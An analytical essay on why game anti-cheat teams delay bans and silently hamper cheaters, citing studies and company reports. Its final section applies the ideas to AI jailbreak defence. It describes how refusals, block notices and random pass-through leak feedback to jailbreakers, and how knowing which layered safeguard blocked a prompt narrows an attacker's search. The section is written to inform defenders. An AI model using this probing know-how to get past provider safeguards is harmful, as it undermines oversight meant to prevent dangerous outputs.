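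The two waves were 127 days apart, and the second was three times as large as the first. A customer who replaced a lost account in a day and escaped the bans Activision issues between waves could have played for more than 99% of that time. Still, the seller evidently either couldn't keep its customers safe for those four months or didn't know it had failed to. Both explanations are consistent with Activision having hidden its detection.

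Valve gives outsiders less information. When a VAC wave hit Counter-Strike 2 in January 2026, several banned players said they were innocent, including a creator of a map that had just been added to the game. Valve had released an update at about the same time and offered no explanation. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* could only suggest that the update had either broken something or improved VAC's detection. Neither cheat makers nor innocent players could tell from the report which had happened.

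During VALORANT's test phase in 2020, Riot accidentally did the opposite of delaying bans by giving cheaters immediate feedback with almost no penalty. Daniel Francesca, a former professional Overwatch player known as dafran, complained publicly about a group of cheaters who kept joining his matches. According to Rubio's *Valorant dev reveals Riot hadn’t actually banned any cheaters*, members of the group told dafran that the game had shown them a "cheater detected" alert and then let them queue for another match. Paul Chamberlain, a Riot developer, explained that the company was moving to a new ban system and had only been removing cheaters' access to the test version, so anyone with a second account that had access could return. He said that real bans were now in place. Before then, a cheat maker could have tested eight features one after another in a single evening.

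## Limiting detected cheaters without telling them

A cheater waiting for a delayed ban can keep spoiling matches. To limit the harm, the operator can weaken the cheater, keep them away from other players, or repair the damage after the ban. But cheaters watch their own results closely, and a sudden run of strange results can reveal that they have been detected.

### What RICOCHET does to a cheater's game

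Activision introduced RICOCHET, its anti-cheat program for Call of Duty, in 2021. According to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Progress Report*, a question-and-answer post from 2022, the team developed silent mitigations because it wanted to keep detected cheaters playing so that it could study them, without letting them ruin everyone else's matches. Activision's 2023 *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* for Season 04 said the aim was to keep cheaters "occupied, in the dark" and unable to spoil the game for anyone else.

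Damage Shield, which Activision (2022) announced in February 2022, was the first of these measures to become public. When the server detects a player tampering with the game, it stops that player from doing critical damage. An Activision representative told PC Gamer that this dramatically reduces the cheater's overall damage. Shots still take off a little health so that the game shows the victim where they are coming from and the victim can fire back. The cheater sees the bullets land without killing anyone. Activision says the cheater wastes ammunition and eventually realises what has happened. According to ONE Esports, some other players had already noticed in January that cheaters were doing them no damage.

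Cloaking hides honest players from the cheater. When the cheater opens fire, the targets vanish from the screen, along with their bullets and sounds, which makes a wallhack useless against them. The targeted player may notice only an enemy spinning in circles, which Activision says is why fewer clips of Cloaking appear online. The cruder Disarm takes away all the cheater's weapons, including their fists.

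Another measure, Quicksand, slowed or froze cheaters by changing the delay on their connection to the server. Sometimes it also scrambled their controls, so that the key for walking forwards moved them backwards. It worked well in tests, but Activision withdrew it because an enemy moving at half speed distracted everyone else in the match.

Activision introduced Splat in Warzone in 2023. The server disables the cheater's parachute, or changes their speed so that a small hop kills them as a 10,000-foot fall would. In its *RICOCHET* report on the launch of Modern Warfare III, Activision hesitates to count Splat as a mitigation "because it's immediately obvious when it happens". Splat is partly meant to reassure honest players, who have more confidence in an anti-cheat program when they can see it working. For the same reason, Activision had already added the RICOCHET logo to the list of kills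 that players see during a match.

While a weakened cheater plays on, the team collects information about the account, the computer and the cheat, uses it to find other people running similar software, and then bans the cheater. According to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) for Season 05 Reloaded, the company bans most cheaters as soon as it detects them, but mitigations disrupted more than 55,000 cheaters that August. Some of them lost their weapons or saw their cars explode, and asked why on social media.

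Activision's evidence that mitigations protect other players is weak. It reported in 2022 that complaints about cheaters fell while mitigations were active, but acknowledged that bans could also explain the fall. In 2023 it said it had applied mitigations to four players in Modern Warfare II for every one that the community reported, and took this as a sign that it was reaching cheaters before they did harm. But player reports are an unreliable measure of cheating. Activision said in its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) for Season 03 that over 60% of the cheating reports in Warzone were against console players, who make up a tiny part of the cheaters it detects.

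The company also says that mitigations affect only verified cheaters, and that neither an unusually good match nor a flood of malicious reports can trigger them. Its verification can still fail. In September 2026, during a test release, Activision wrongly banned FormaL, a professional player, because two separate detections had overlapped unusually. Parreno (2026), in *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban*, noted that Activision had never admitted to a false ban before. FormaL's team complained publicly, and Activision quickly reversed the decision. If the server had quietly weakened his guns instead, he would have had no notice to appeal and might have blamed the game or his own aim.

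### Decoy players and a hidden trap

Activision also uses fake players, called Hallucinations, that only a cheater can perceive. *Reversing Anti-Cheat's Detection-Generation Cycle With Configurable Hallucinations* (Durst and Taylor, 2023) explains how they work. Many times a second, the server works out where every player is, writes this into a snapshot and sends it to the players' computers. To make a decoy, the server copies a real player's entry into an empty slot in the snapshot and changes the copy's position or movement. In the computer's memory the copy looks like any other enemy, so a wallhack draws it and an aimbot aims at it. The server places it where an honest player could not see it, for example behind their back or too far away for the game to draw. The server makes the copy after finishing its own calculations, so nobody can bump into the decoy or lose a match because of it.

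Decoys confuse verified cheaters by mimicking the movements of someone in the match, so the cheater can't tell at first glance which enemy is real. They can also test suspects. The server secretly places a decoy that never appears on the suspect's screen. A player who aims at it reveals that they are cheating, and the game doesn't have to alert them.

Decoy players are older than RICOCHET. Two add-ons for Counter-Strike 1.6 servers placed fake players inside the map or directly above a suspect, but they became useless once cheat makers learned to ignore anyone in those places. Durst and Taylor propose to keep changing how the decoys behave. They argue that anti-cheat teams normally have the harder job. A team might spend a long time building a check for perfect 180-degree turns onto an enemy's head, and a cheat maker could then evade it by adding a few deliberate mistakes with fifty lines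 of code. With decoys, the cheat maker has the harder job of recognising the fakes, while the operator only has to make them act differently.

The decoys depend on human movement being easier to imitate than to tell from an imitation. Decoy answers to jailbreakers need some form of the same assumption. Durst and Taylor tested their decoys against three popular cheat programs, and every feature they could try treated the decoys as real. This shows that the decoys worked on cheats whose makers had not yet adapted to them. Durst and Taylor expected the makers to detect the first, simple versions.

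Valve caught Dota 2 cheaters with a trap that did not affect matches. The cheats read information that the game keeps on the player's computer but doesn't display. According to PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap before banning them*, Valve learned of the flaw that allowed this and released a patch that added a section of data the game itself would never read, so any program that read it was a cheat. Valve called this a honeypot and said it had "extremely high confidence that every ban was well-deserved", as quoted in 80 Level's *Valve Banned 40,000 Cheaters in Dota*.

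Valve announced more than 40,000 permanent bans on February 21, 2023 (mxdwn, 2023). *Valve uses "honeypot" to catch and permanently ban 40,000 cheaters in Dota* (Kerr, 2023) reports that Valve issued the bans over a few weeks, but Valve's statement refers to the accounts "banned today", so the cheating more likely took place over those few weeks. By the time of the announcement, Valve had fixed the flaw that let the cheats work, so it lost little by explaining the honeypot. The honeypot kept the detection secret, but the cheats worked as well as ever until the bans, so it did not protect the people playing against those accounts.

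### Separate pools and conditions for staying

Call of Duty can also move suspicious accounts into matches with one another. Players call this a shadowban, and Activision calls it Limited Matchmaking. A sudden change in an account's behaviour or improbably good results on a new account can trigger it. The account stays in the separate pool while the team examines the evidence. Activision stresses that accounts in the pool are only suspected of cheating and may turn out to be innocent.

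In March 2025, less than 0.15% of players were in the pool as suspects themselves. But a suspect's whole party has to play there too, because the suspect could otherwise escape by joining friends. In September 2025, Activision said that more than 75% of the people in the pool had come in this way. If both figures held at the same time in a game with ten million players, up to 15,000 suspects could have brought in more than 45,000 others.

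Activision originally didn't tell players whether they were in the pool, and many guessed wrongly. Windows Central reported that some took any match with high latency or an obvious cheater as proof. Since September 2025, the game has notified players when it restricts their account and warned the rest of their party. This concession to innocent players also helps cheaters, because a cheat maker can now run a new build on a fresh account and see whether a notice appears. The result is slightly ambiguous, since the account's results rather than the software may have triggered the notice, but the maker could reduce that uncertainty by playing badly on purpose.

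Riot has a similar halfway measure, Vanguard Restrictions, for players whose behaviour is very suspicious and for some detected cheaters it wants to give another chance. To keep playing, they must make their computers harder to cheat on. Chavez explains that Riot first required a recent version of Windows, because older ones have more holes through which a cheat can reach the kernel. It then required the Trusted Platform Module and Secure Boot, a Windows feature that stops cheats from loading before the operating system does. When he wrote, Riot was also considering a feature that controls which plug-in devices can read the computer's memory, because some cheaters use such devices to copy the game's data without running any software that Windows could inspect.

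A restricted player who cheats again lasts longer before being banned. Chavez says this doesn't raise the share of matches with a cheater in them, because cheating is harder while restricted. The player knows about the restriction but can't be sure it means Riot has detected the cheating, since Riot imposes the same conditions on people it only suspects.

### Giving back lost ranking points

An operator can also reverse some of the damage after a ban. Riot Games' *VALORANT Patch Notes 10.05* announced the launch of Ranked Rollback, which Chavez had promised in 2024. Sportskeeda dates the patch to March 18, 2025. A player who lost ranking points in a match against a confirmed cheater within the past week gets a message showing the refund, and receives the points after completing one more ranked match before the current Act, a part of VALORANT's season, ends. Riot caps the refunds per Act,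 but Sportskeeda noted that it had not disclosed the cap.

One player complained about cheaters whom Riot takes more than a week to detect. Delayed bans cause the same problem. If a cheater plays every day and Riot bans them on the fourteenth day, players who lost to them in the first week get nothing back. Call of Duty's system, which Activision announced the same month, started with a two-week window and would have covered all of those players. It can also take points away from players who won alongside a cheater. Refunds suit an operator that wants to keep its detections secret, because the cheater has already been banned by the time anyone receives one, but they can't give players back the time they spent on a hopeless match.

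### How much each measure gives away

The table orders the measures by how soon a cheater is likely to notice them. Activision has commented on this only for Damage Shield and Splat, so the other entries are estimates based on what the cheater sees.

| Measure | What other players gain before the ban | When the cheater notices |
|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 honeypot | Nothing | At the ban |
| Decoy testing a suspect | Nothing | When the cheat's maker learns to recognise decoys |
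| Decoys against a known cheater | Some of the cheater's attention goes to fake enemies | After several encounters |
| Cloaking | The cheater can't see them | Within a match |
| Damage Shield | They survive most gunfights | After a few gunfights |
| Disarm | The cheater can't shoot them | At once |
| Splat | The cheater is dead | At once |
| Restricted pool, since September 2025 | Few of them meet the cheater | At once, from a notice |
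| Vanguard Restrictions | Cheating becomes harder | At once, from the conditions |

The measures that protect other players best are mostly the ones a cheater notices soonest, which seems hard to avoid. Suppose a gun normally kills in five hits. If the server raises that to six for the cheater, the cheater probably won't notice, but the victims gain very little. Raising it to 50 keeps the victims safe, but the cheater will notice within a minute.

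An obvious mitigation can therefore cancel the benefit of delaying a ban. With a three-week delay, the maker of an eight-feature cheat needed three accounts and three weeks to find the detected feature. If the server applies Damage Shield on the first day, the maker can find it in an evening with the same three accounts.

An operator can make it harder for cheat makers to test whether a build has been detected by applying the measure only some of the time. Suppose the measure is obvious whenever it is applied, and the operator applies it in one match in ten, chosen at random. A maker who wants to be 95% sure that a build is undetected then has to play 29 matches without seeing it (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The maker needs only five matches if the operator applies it in half of them, and two if it applies it in nine out of ten. But at one match in ten, the cheater plays at full strength in the other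 nine. Activision says it may use Splat at random, though it gives "for fun" as the reason.

Telling people can work better when they are casual users with no interest in how the detection works. In 2023 Activision began warning and penalising players who used devices that alter a controller's input to improve their aim. Use of these devices fell by 59% in the first two weeks. That figure may overstate the policy's effect, because cheat makers began looking for ways around the detection as soon as Activision announced it, and the company can't count devices it no longer detects.

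Activision has since put more weight on keeping cheaters out. In an interview reported in GamerHeadlines' *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews* (2026), David Andrews, who runs security for Call of Duty, said he now prefers to block cheaters before a match and remove the rest quickly, although he accepts that every ban can give cheat makers feedback. According to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) for Season 02, a Microsoft service checks that a PC hasn't been tampered with before its owner can join a ranked match. The restricted pool still exists, and *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Lead Took Questions on Cheating and Ranked Play* (Kicevski, 2026) lists it among the subjects on which Andrews answered players' questions that November.

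Activision's newest measure avoids the trade-off by applying to honest players and cheaters alike. In Modern Warfare 4, the server withholds an opponent's position from any player who shouldn't be able to see that opponent, as KitGuru reported before the game's October 2026 release. A wallhack therefore can't show hidden opponents. This does much of what Cloaking does, but a cheat maker who encounters it learns nothing about whether Activision has detected the cheat. It doesn't stop an aimbot once the enemy is in plain view.

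## Evidence on whether delayed bans reduce cheating

There is no known controlled comparison of instant and delayed bans. Operators explain why they wait and publish figures about cheating, but none has published what happened when it banned some cheaters at once and others later. Researchers have mostly studied other questions. Alangari and Alharbi assessed 88 papers on defences against cheating by how well the defences detect cheats, how much they slow the game, how far they intrude on privacy and how well they scale, but did not include the timing of bans among their criteria.

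A large operator could test whether delayed bans reduce cheating. For example, it could take its next 40 detection checks, ban immediately on a random 20 and wait two weeks on the rest, then compare how long each check keeps finding new accounts and how many matches cheaters spoil in the meantime. It would have to randomise by cheat or by check, not by player. If half of a seller's customers were banned on the first day, the seller would repair the cheat for everyone, including the customers whose bans were still to come. Any company that ran this test would have a good reason to keep the result private. The existing evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from the operators.

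### Why ban counts say little

Valve banned about 95,000 accounts in a single VAC wave in 2018. The size of a wave depends heavily on how long the operator has been holding detections. If VAC marks 3,000 accounts a day and Valve bans them monthly, each wave contains 90,000 accounts. If Valve bans them weekly, each wave contains 21,000, but the yearly total is the same. A big wave may mean that a check went unnoticed for months, or that Valve took months to build one while thousands of people cheated. The count also excludes cheaters the check missed.

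Ban totals count some people more than once. Riot Games reported in winter 2023 that most VALORANT bans hit repeat offenders, who use several accounts to cheat on the same machine. By the second half of 2024, according to Chavez, Riot had banned over 3.6 million VALORANT accounts for cheating in four years, or about 2,500 a day. The number of people behind those accounts must be much smaller. Chavez also wrote that bans had risen in the preceding months, partly because the game had become more popular, while the share of games with a cheater had held steady.

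A high ban count can mean that more people are cheating. Ensigame's *Valorant developers can ban more than 10000 accounts per day* reports that Riot banned over 130,000 accounts during one Christmas and New Year period, with at least 4,000 bans every day. If this was the break at the end of 2024, when Riot had stopped releasing new detections, the company was banning people faster than its long-run average because far more of them were cheating.

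The totals also depend on what the operator chooses to count. In the week from August 31, 2026, the shooter Delta Force recorded 1,419 ten-year bans and 116,764 account bans that it attributed to economic security, according to *Delta Force Reports 1,419 10-Year Bans* (Kicevski, 2026). That September, *Riot Penalizes 296,416 Accounts for Rank Manipulation* (Kicevski, 2026) reported that Riot had banned or suspended 296,416 accounts across VALORANT and League of Legends since late 2025. That total covers people who manipulate their rank, typically by having a better player log in and win matches for them. Riot's system catches them by comparing how an account plays with its usual skill level, according to Out of Games' *Riot's Vanguard Anti-Boost Hits VALORANT*. Rank manipulation doesn't require cheat software, so the total doesn't show how long Riot's cheat detections last.

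### Matches before a ban, and the cheating that remains

Riot publishes two more useful measures. One is how many games a cheater plays before being banned. In VALORANT, the median was six in 2024, which Koskinas called the second-fastest year on record. The other is the share of ranked games with a cheater in them. It spiked after Riot's holiday code freeze but was back below 1% worldwide in January 2025. Riot's figure for VALORANT and League of Legends together is about 0.7%.

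These numbers are good evidence that an operator can delay some of its bans and still keep cheating rare. They don't show that the delay helps, because Riot also runs a kernel driver, bans computers as well as accounts, and makes suspicious players turn on Windows security features. Some of its success depends on local rules. Koskinas writes that players in South Korea need a national identity number, so a banned cheater there has to buy a new identity. He calls this remarkably effective, and it would presumably work just as well if Riot banned all cheaters within an hour.

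It is also hard to tell how many of the six games result from deliberate delay. Koskinas says six is the fastest Riot can manage with current technology, while Chavez says Vanguard often recognises a cheater immediately and Riot chooses to wait. Both can be true if six is the fastest Riot can go without revealing its checks. Secrecy would give the median cheater four extra games if Riot could otherwise ban them after two, but only one if it would otherwise take five. Riot hasn't published the number of games between detection and ban, which an outsider would need to estimate how much extra cheating the policy allows.

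Riot's prevalence figures also depend on its own detections, so they leave out any cheat that Riot doesn't know about. Player reports offer a partial check, since players can report cheaters whom Vanguard has missed. According to WIN.gg's *Valorant devs are asking players to report cheaters more often*, Paul Chamberlain, then VALORANT's anti-cheat lead, said that Riot compares the percentage of players reported for cheating with the percentage it detects. He thought a rise in reports mattered even if many were wrong, because it meant that players had lost confidence in the game. Chamberlain's post, *VALORANT Anti-Cheat*, asked players to report every suspicious match. Such requests raise the number of reports whether or not cheating has changed, so reports are a poor way to compare one year's ban policy with the next.

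### How many cheaters a first look misses

When an operator delays bans, any count of recent cheaters is incomplete when it is made. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Identify As A Human Does*, measured this gap in Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, the predecessor of Counter-Strike 2. To train HAWK, a detector that looks for cheaters in recordings of finished matches, they collected recordings covering 56,041 player records from a platform that runs its own anti-cheat programs and human reviews. They used the platform's ban list to label who had cheated.

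They copied that list twice, first on the last day of data collection and again 65 days later. In the part of the data they used to check and test the detector, the first copy identified 3,740 cheaters and the second added 999. The first copy therefore missed 21% of the cheaters the platform had banned by the time of the second. Some of the 999 may have started cheating only after the recorded match, so the true share may be smaller.

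Other cheaters were on neither list. The researchers took 60 players whom HAWK classified as cheaters but the platform still listed as honest, and had three experienced players watch their matches. The reviewers found 27 suspicious. The platform confirmed that 12 of those had used an aimbot or a wallhack and banned them, while the other 15 appeared to be accounts that better players had been using. Because HAWK selected these 60, the result can't be extended to ordinary players, but it shows that even a ban list more than two months old can miss cheaters.

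Later bans raise an operator's cheating figures for past months, which matters when judging delayed bans from its charts. Suppose a company reports that 0.8% of last month's matches had a cheater. If later bans add cheaters in the same proportion as in this dataset, the figure would rise to about 1%. An operator that switched from delayed to instant bans would count recent cheaters sooner, so cheating might appear to have increased even if it hadn't. An operator can correct for accounts that it has marked but not yet banned, but not for cheats that it has no check for.

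The same paper gives a rough idea of ordinary delay on this platform. Bans took an average of 5.9 days for aimbots and 4.5 for wallhacks, while HAWK needed about four minutes to analyse a match. But HAWK flagged 2,968 players in the aimbot test data, of whom only 642 were on the first ban list. The platform banned another 97 of them during the next 65 days. Banning everyone HAWK flagged would have closed about three accounts that the operator had no other reason to suspect for every confirmed cheater. Zhang and colleagues therefore want a human to review each case, and this review accounts for part of any delay.

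Their data also included a mass ban on aimbots partway through the collection period. They write that cheat makers usually update their programs within a few days of a mass ban, though they don't measure this. HAWK's accuracy varied only slightly afterwards. This suggests that checks on how a person plays stay accurate after a ban wave better than checks on the cheat's code, and so have less need for delayed bans. However, no cheat maker had tried to beat HAWK, because nobody was using it to ban people.

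### What cheat prices and status pages show

Collins and colleagues at the University of Birmingham and the University of Warwick provided the best independent evidence on whether stronger defences hurt cheat sellers. Between September and December 2023, they tested the anti-cheat software that runs on the player's computer in 11 shooters. They wrote 14 small tests, such as changing a game file, injecting code into the game or loading a driver that Microsoft had not signed. They avoided commercial cheats partly because using them in live matches would have been unfair to other players. They ran each test in the game's menu and during a match, waited up to two full matches for a reaction, and ranked the games by what was blocked or detected and how severe the response was.

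Cheats for games that ranked as well defended cost more and, according to the sellers' status pages, were available for less of the time. The correlation between the strength of a game's defenses and cheat uptime was −0.765.

| Game, from strongest defence to weakest | Cheats followed | Average share of 37 days listed as working |
|---|---|---|
| VALORANT | 17 | 50% |
| Fortnite | 29 | 69.8% |
| Battlefield 2042 | 9 | 87.7% |
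| Rainbow Six Siege | 16 | 83.3% |
| The Finals | 17 | 83.4% |
| Overwatch 2 | 10 | 73.8% |
| Apex Legends | 25 | 77.2% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 15 | 72.4% |
| Counter-Strike 2 (tied) | 11 | 86.2% |
| Team Fortress 2 (tied) | 1 | 100% |
| Battlefield 1 | 3 | 98.0% |

Technical strength seems to matter, but the study doesn't show whether delay does. Riot and Valve both delay bans, yet their games are near opposite ends of the table, so any benefit from delay didn't make up for the weakness of Valve's checks. Collins and colleagues didn't record ban timing as a variable, and even if they had, eleven games would be too few to separate its effect from the games' other differences.

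The uptime figures also don't measure how long cheats go undetected. A status page shows what the seller knows, and operators delay bans to keep sellers from learning that a cheat has been detected. If Valve marks every user of a cheat on the 1st and bans them on the 20th, the page will list the cheat as working for those 19 days. Such delays could explain some of the difference between VALORANT's 50% and Counter-Strike 2's 86.2%, though a simpler explanation is that VAC stopped only the most basic attacks in the researchers' tests. Game updates also take cheats offline. Half of the monitored cheats for The Finals stopped working within a day of one small patch, with no sign that anyone had been banned.

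In every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat remained available for the whole period, so customers who could find it had no downtime.

The market data also include EngineOwning, the seller that Activision had targeted with two large ban waves. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025), a conference talk based partly on the earlier research, shows it as the most visited of the cheat sites listed, with about 510,000 visits a month in the autumn of 2023, compared with about 197,000 for the next site. EngineOwning was also among the cheapest, at an average of $13.80 for a month's cheat. Activision's waves may have driven away many customers who later returned or were replaced, but they evidently didn't put EngineOwning out of business.

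### What the other players pay

Every match a cheater plays while waiting for a ban affects nine other VALORANT players, so the median cheater of 2024 affected up to 54. Riot was banning around 900,000 accounts a year in the period Chavez describes. Letting each account play one more match could have added up to 8.1 million cases a year of a player sharing a match with a cheater. The real number would be lower, because cheaters often play together and Riot bans some repeat offenders on their hardware alone.

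Quick bans can lead cheaters to do more harm in each match they play. Koskinas says that cheaters who expect to lose their accounts soon have begun to cheat as blatantly as possible in their few remaining games, a habit known as ragehacking. A cheater who hopes to survive for a month has a reason to play more subtly. Counts of matches played before a ban don't reflect this difference, so they may slightly overstate the harm from delay.

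Waiting could also create new cheaters. Kim and Tsvetkova (2020), in *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization*, studied 1,146,941 matches of PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds (PUBG), a shooter in which up to 100 people fight until one player or team remains. The matches took place in March 2019 on a South Korean server run by Kakao Games. Of the almost two million players, Kakao banned 6,161 for cheating, about 0.3%. Even so, about 9% of the matches included a cheater, 60% of players met one during the month, and cheaters killed about 15% of players at least once.

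Kakao published the date of each ban but not when the cheating started, so the researchers estimated the start from the day a player's kills became unusually frequent and fast. Where they had enough data, players cheated for four days on average before a ban, and most commonly two. They assumed two days for the rest, about half of all the cheaters.

They then counted how often someone met a cheater and began cheating within a week. To see how often this would happen by chance, they reshuffled the players within each match 1,000 times, keeping teams together and exchanging cheaters only with other cheaters, and counted again. The count was higher than chance only among people who had both seen a cheater and been killed by one, and most clearly among those who had experienced each at least twice.

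The method can't measure the size of the effect, which Kim and Tsvetkova describe as weak. They also ran several tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. They counted a player as having seen a cheater if the cheater killed at least two other people while the player was still in the match, so the player may not have noticed. Players who started cheating but were never caught count as honest. The result is a reason for further study, but it doesn't show that every encounter with a cheater makes people more likely to cheat.

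It does suggest that a longer wait could do disproportionate harm, because the number of players who meet cheaters repeatedly grows faster than the total number of encounters. If cheaters kill players at random, at a rate of 0.1 kills per player per month, about 0.5% of players will be killed twice or more in a month. If the operator leaves cheaters in the game twice as long and the rate doubles to 0.2, the share rises to about 1.8%, nearly four times as many. Real encounters are less random, because people who play all day meet more cheaters.

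Kim and Tsvetkova also describe earlier work by Zuo and colleagues, who found that honest players on Steam were more likely to start cheating if they were connected to cheaters who had gone unpunished. This could apply to delayed bans, since a cheater whose ban is three weeks away still looks unpunished. But friends are often already alike, so the result may reflect who befriends cheaters more than the effect of punishment.

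Operators may also delay bans for commercial reasons. Zhang and colleagues say that the staff who handle bans sometimes tolerate cheaters because they bring in money, and that the operator of a paid game may postpone a ban until the refund period is over. When complaints rise, they say, the staff carry out a mass ban to restore confidence. They cite no company or document for these claims. If this does happen, some ban waves are timed for commercial reasons and not to protect a detection method.

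### When the operator bans the wrong person

In October 2023 AMD released a graphics driver whose Anti-Lag+ feature shortened the delay between a player's input and the picture by changing code inside Counter-Strike 2. VAC treats changed game code as cheating, so it banned people who had turned the feature on. Valve told players not to use it and promised to identify and unban those affected, and AMD withdrew the driver. Valve could reverse these bans together because they had a single cause, as it had with its bans of the 12,000 innocent Modern Warfare 2 players.

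The January 2026 wave in the same game was harder to judge because Valve did not explain it and guilty players also claim to be innocent. Chavez says cheaters commonly claim that someone stole their account, so an innocent player's complaint is easy to dismiss.

Delaying bans can increase or reduce the number of innocent players banned, depending on whether the operator monitors the accounts it has marked. Suppose a faulty check wrongly marks 500 players a day as cheaters. With instant bans, complaints start within hours, but if the operator needs three days to find the cause, it has banned 1,500 innocent people. With a silent two-week wait, players don't know they have been marked, so they don't complain. If the operator isn't monitoring the marks, it bans 7,000 innocent people on the fourteenth day. If it is monitoring them and notices the jump after three days, it bans none. Delay removes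 the warning that complaints would have given, so the operator has to review the marked accounts routinely before every wave.

Banning in batches makes a large mistake easier to recognise, because thousands of wrongly banned players can compare their experiences and find a shared cause, such as a driver they all installed. It doesn't help with scattered mistakes. If one in 1,000 of the bans in the 2018 VAC wave had been wrong, about 95 innocent people would have been mixed in with almost 95,000 cheaters, with nothing in common that would help Valve find them.

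Riot's most concrete figure is for a different kind of mistake, banning players whose accounts were stolen. Chavez says Riot eventually reverses 4% of VALORANT's cheating bans for this reason, which would be about 144,000 bans if the rate applied to all 3.6 million. Vanguard correctly detected cheating on these accounts, but the owners hadn't done it. Delaying a ban gives the thief more time with the account, and an owner who recovers it on the third day may lose it again on the fourteenth. But the delay also gives Riot more time to notice that someone new has logged in. Riot hasn't said how many stolen accounts it catches before the ban.

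Hardware bans can also affect people who never cheated. Litchfield (2026), in *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU*, reported on a player who said a used processor came with its previous owner's ban. Riot's anti-cheat chief disputed parts of the story. The mechanism is at least plausible, since some processors contain the security chip that Vanguard uses to identify a computer, and a buyer cannot see its history.

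### Are operators moving to faster bans?

Several large games now end a match when they detect a cheater, as Valve's VAC Live has done since Counter-Strike 2 came out in 2023. Ensigame reports that Riot also ends matches when it detects "public" cheats, which are widely available, and bans the people using them immediately. On consoles, Riot has tried ending matches and notifying players instead of banning cheaters, according to Chavez. Activision says it bans most cheaters immediately.

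However, Riot still delays some bans. In January 2025 Koskinas referred to a monthly ban wave against North American cheaters who read the game's memory with a separate device, a setup that can cost more than $1,000. This fits Ensigame's account of his posts, in which he attributed the days with the most bans to action against particular private cheats. It makes sense to treat private cheats differently from public ones. A public cheat has so many users that its maker will soon learn of any detection, and the operator can download the cheat and study it again. A private cheat has few customers and is harder for the operator to obtain, so a check that detects it is more valuable and takes longer to replace.

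This mixture is not new. When Chamberlain led VALORANT's anti-cheat team, he told players that Riot used ban waves to keep cheat makers uncertain and manual reviews to remove the most disruptive cheaters sooner. This can considerably reduce the harm from delay, because the cheaters who ruin the most matches leave first. Early bans do give cheat makers some information, but when a player has killed everyone in the match with impossible shots, any of the victims could have reported them, so cheat makers learn little about Vanguard from the ban.

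The clearest disagreement is over whether to block cheaters before they play. Koskinas argued in 2025 that outright blocking lets cheat makers instantly test versions until one gets through, so Riot has to let some cheaters back in. David Andrews of Call of Duty prefers to keep them out. The two companies are partly talking about different kinds of check. Call of Duty's ranked mode requires a PC to pass a security test that Activision has announced publicly, so a cheat maker learns nothing from failing it that wasn't already public. But a check for one particular private cheat works only until the cheat's maker discovers the check.

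## What a jailbreaker learns from each response

Jailbreakers learn about a provider's classifier from the replies to their prompts, and these replies are much harder to withhold than a ban. An aimbot keeps hitting its targets after the operator has detected it, so a cheat maker who watches it work learns nothing about detection. A jailbreak is meant to get an answer, so a jailbreaker who receives one has what they wanted and knows that the prompt works, while one who doesn't knows that something stopped it. To hide the detection completely, the provider has to hand over the harmful content or fake it.

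Randomness doesn't help much either. If a provider let half of all detected jailbreaks through at random, as a game operator might spare half of the accounts it detects, the user could resend the same prompt and have a 94% chance of at least one answer within four tries (1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94).

### Four ways to respond

A provider that has detected a jailbreak has four basic options.

| Response | What the attacker learns | What harm follows | What an innocent user experiences |
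|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and explain | That the prompt failed, and roughly why | None from this prompt, but the attacker can try a better one at once | Can rephrase the request or complain |
| Block without explanation | That the prompt failed | None from this prompt, and the next attempt is less well informed | Has to guess what went wrong |
| Answer truthfully and record it | Nothing, until the provider acts on the record | The attacker has the harmful content | Gets the answer |
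| Answer falsely and record it | Nothing, until the attacker finds out that the answer is false | Little, if the false answer is useless | Gets false information without knowing it |

The right choice depends mostly on how much damage one answer can do. If someone uses a jailbreak to write spam, the provider may reasonably answer, keep the record and deal with the account later, since the spammer could have used an open-weight model instead. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, even one truthful answer may do too much harm. Game operators rarely face this problem, because a single match with a cheater in it does little harm.

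When the classifier mistakenly flags an innocent user's request, the worst outcome for that user is a false answer and the best is a truthful one.

### The signals in a response

The answer itself is the signal a jailbreaker wants most, but honest users want it too, and a provider can hide it only by not giving it. How useful the answer is as feedback depends on whether the reader can judge it. A chemist would notice a wrong step in a synthesis, but a novice might mistake a decoy for a real answer.

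A refusal comes from the model itself, usually as a few sentences of text that may include a reason or an offer of safer help. Someone with a legitimate question needs this explanation to know whether adding context would help. A provider can train the model to explain less, but the user will still see that it refused.

The software around the model produces block notices, and the provider can make them as vague as it likes. OpenAI tells users of its coding agent, Codex, when a request needs additional safety checks. If the answer fails those checks, the user sees "This content can't be shown". Older notices mentioned multiple flags for possible cybersecurity or biological risk, so users learn less from the newer wording about which risk the system flagged.

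Jailbreakers benefit much more than other users from knowing which safeguard blocked a request. Someone asking how to store a vaccine doesn't care whether a classifier blocked the question or the answer. An attacker's task is like opening a combination lock with three dials of 100 positions each. If each dial clicks at the right position, opening the lock takes at most 300 tries, but without the clicks it can take a million. Safeguards aren't as independent as dials, because wording that gets past one can make the prompt less effective against the next, but an attacker who knows where a prompt failed still has far less to search.

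Many classifiers replace the blocked answer with a fixed text. People who run their own tests know that text and can count the blocks exactly, but an outside attacker doesn't know it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals a guardrail causes, treats how an outsider can tell the guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals as a research problem in its own right. In one of its tests, the guardrail produced 30 refusals and the model 44, so an attacker who attributed them all to either one would often have been wrong.

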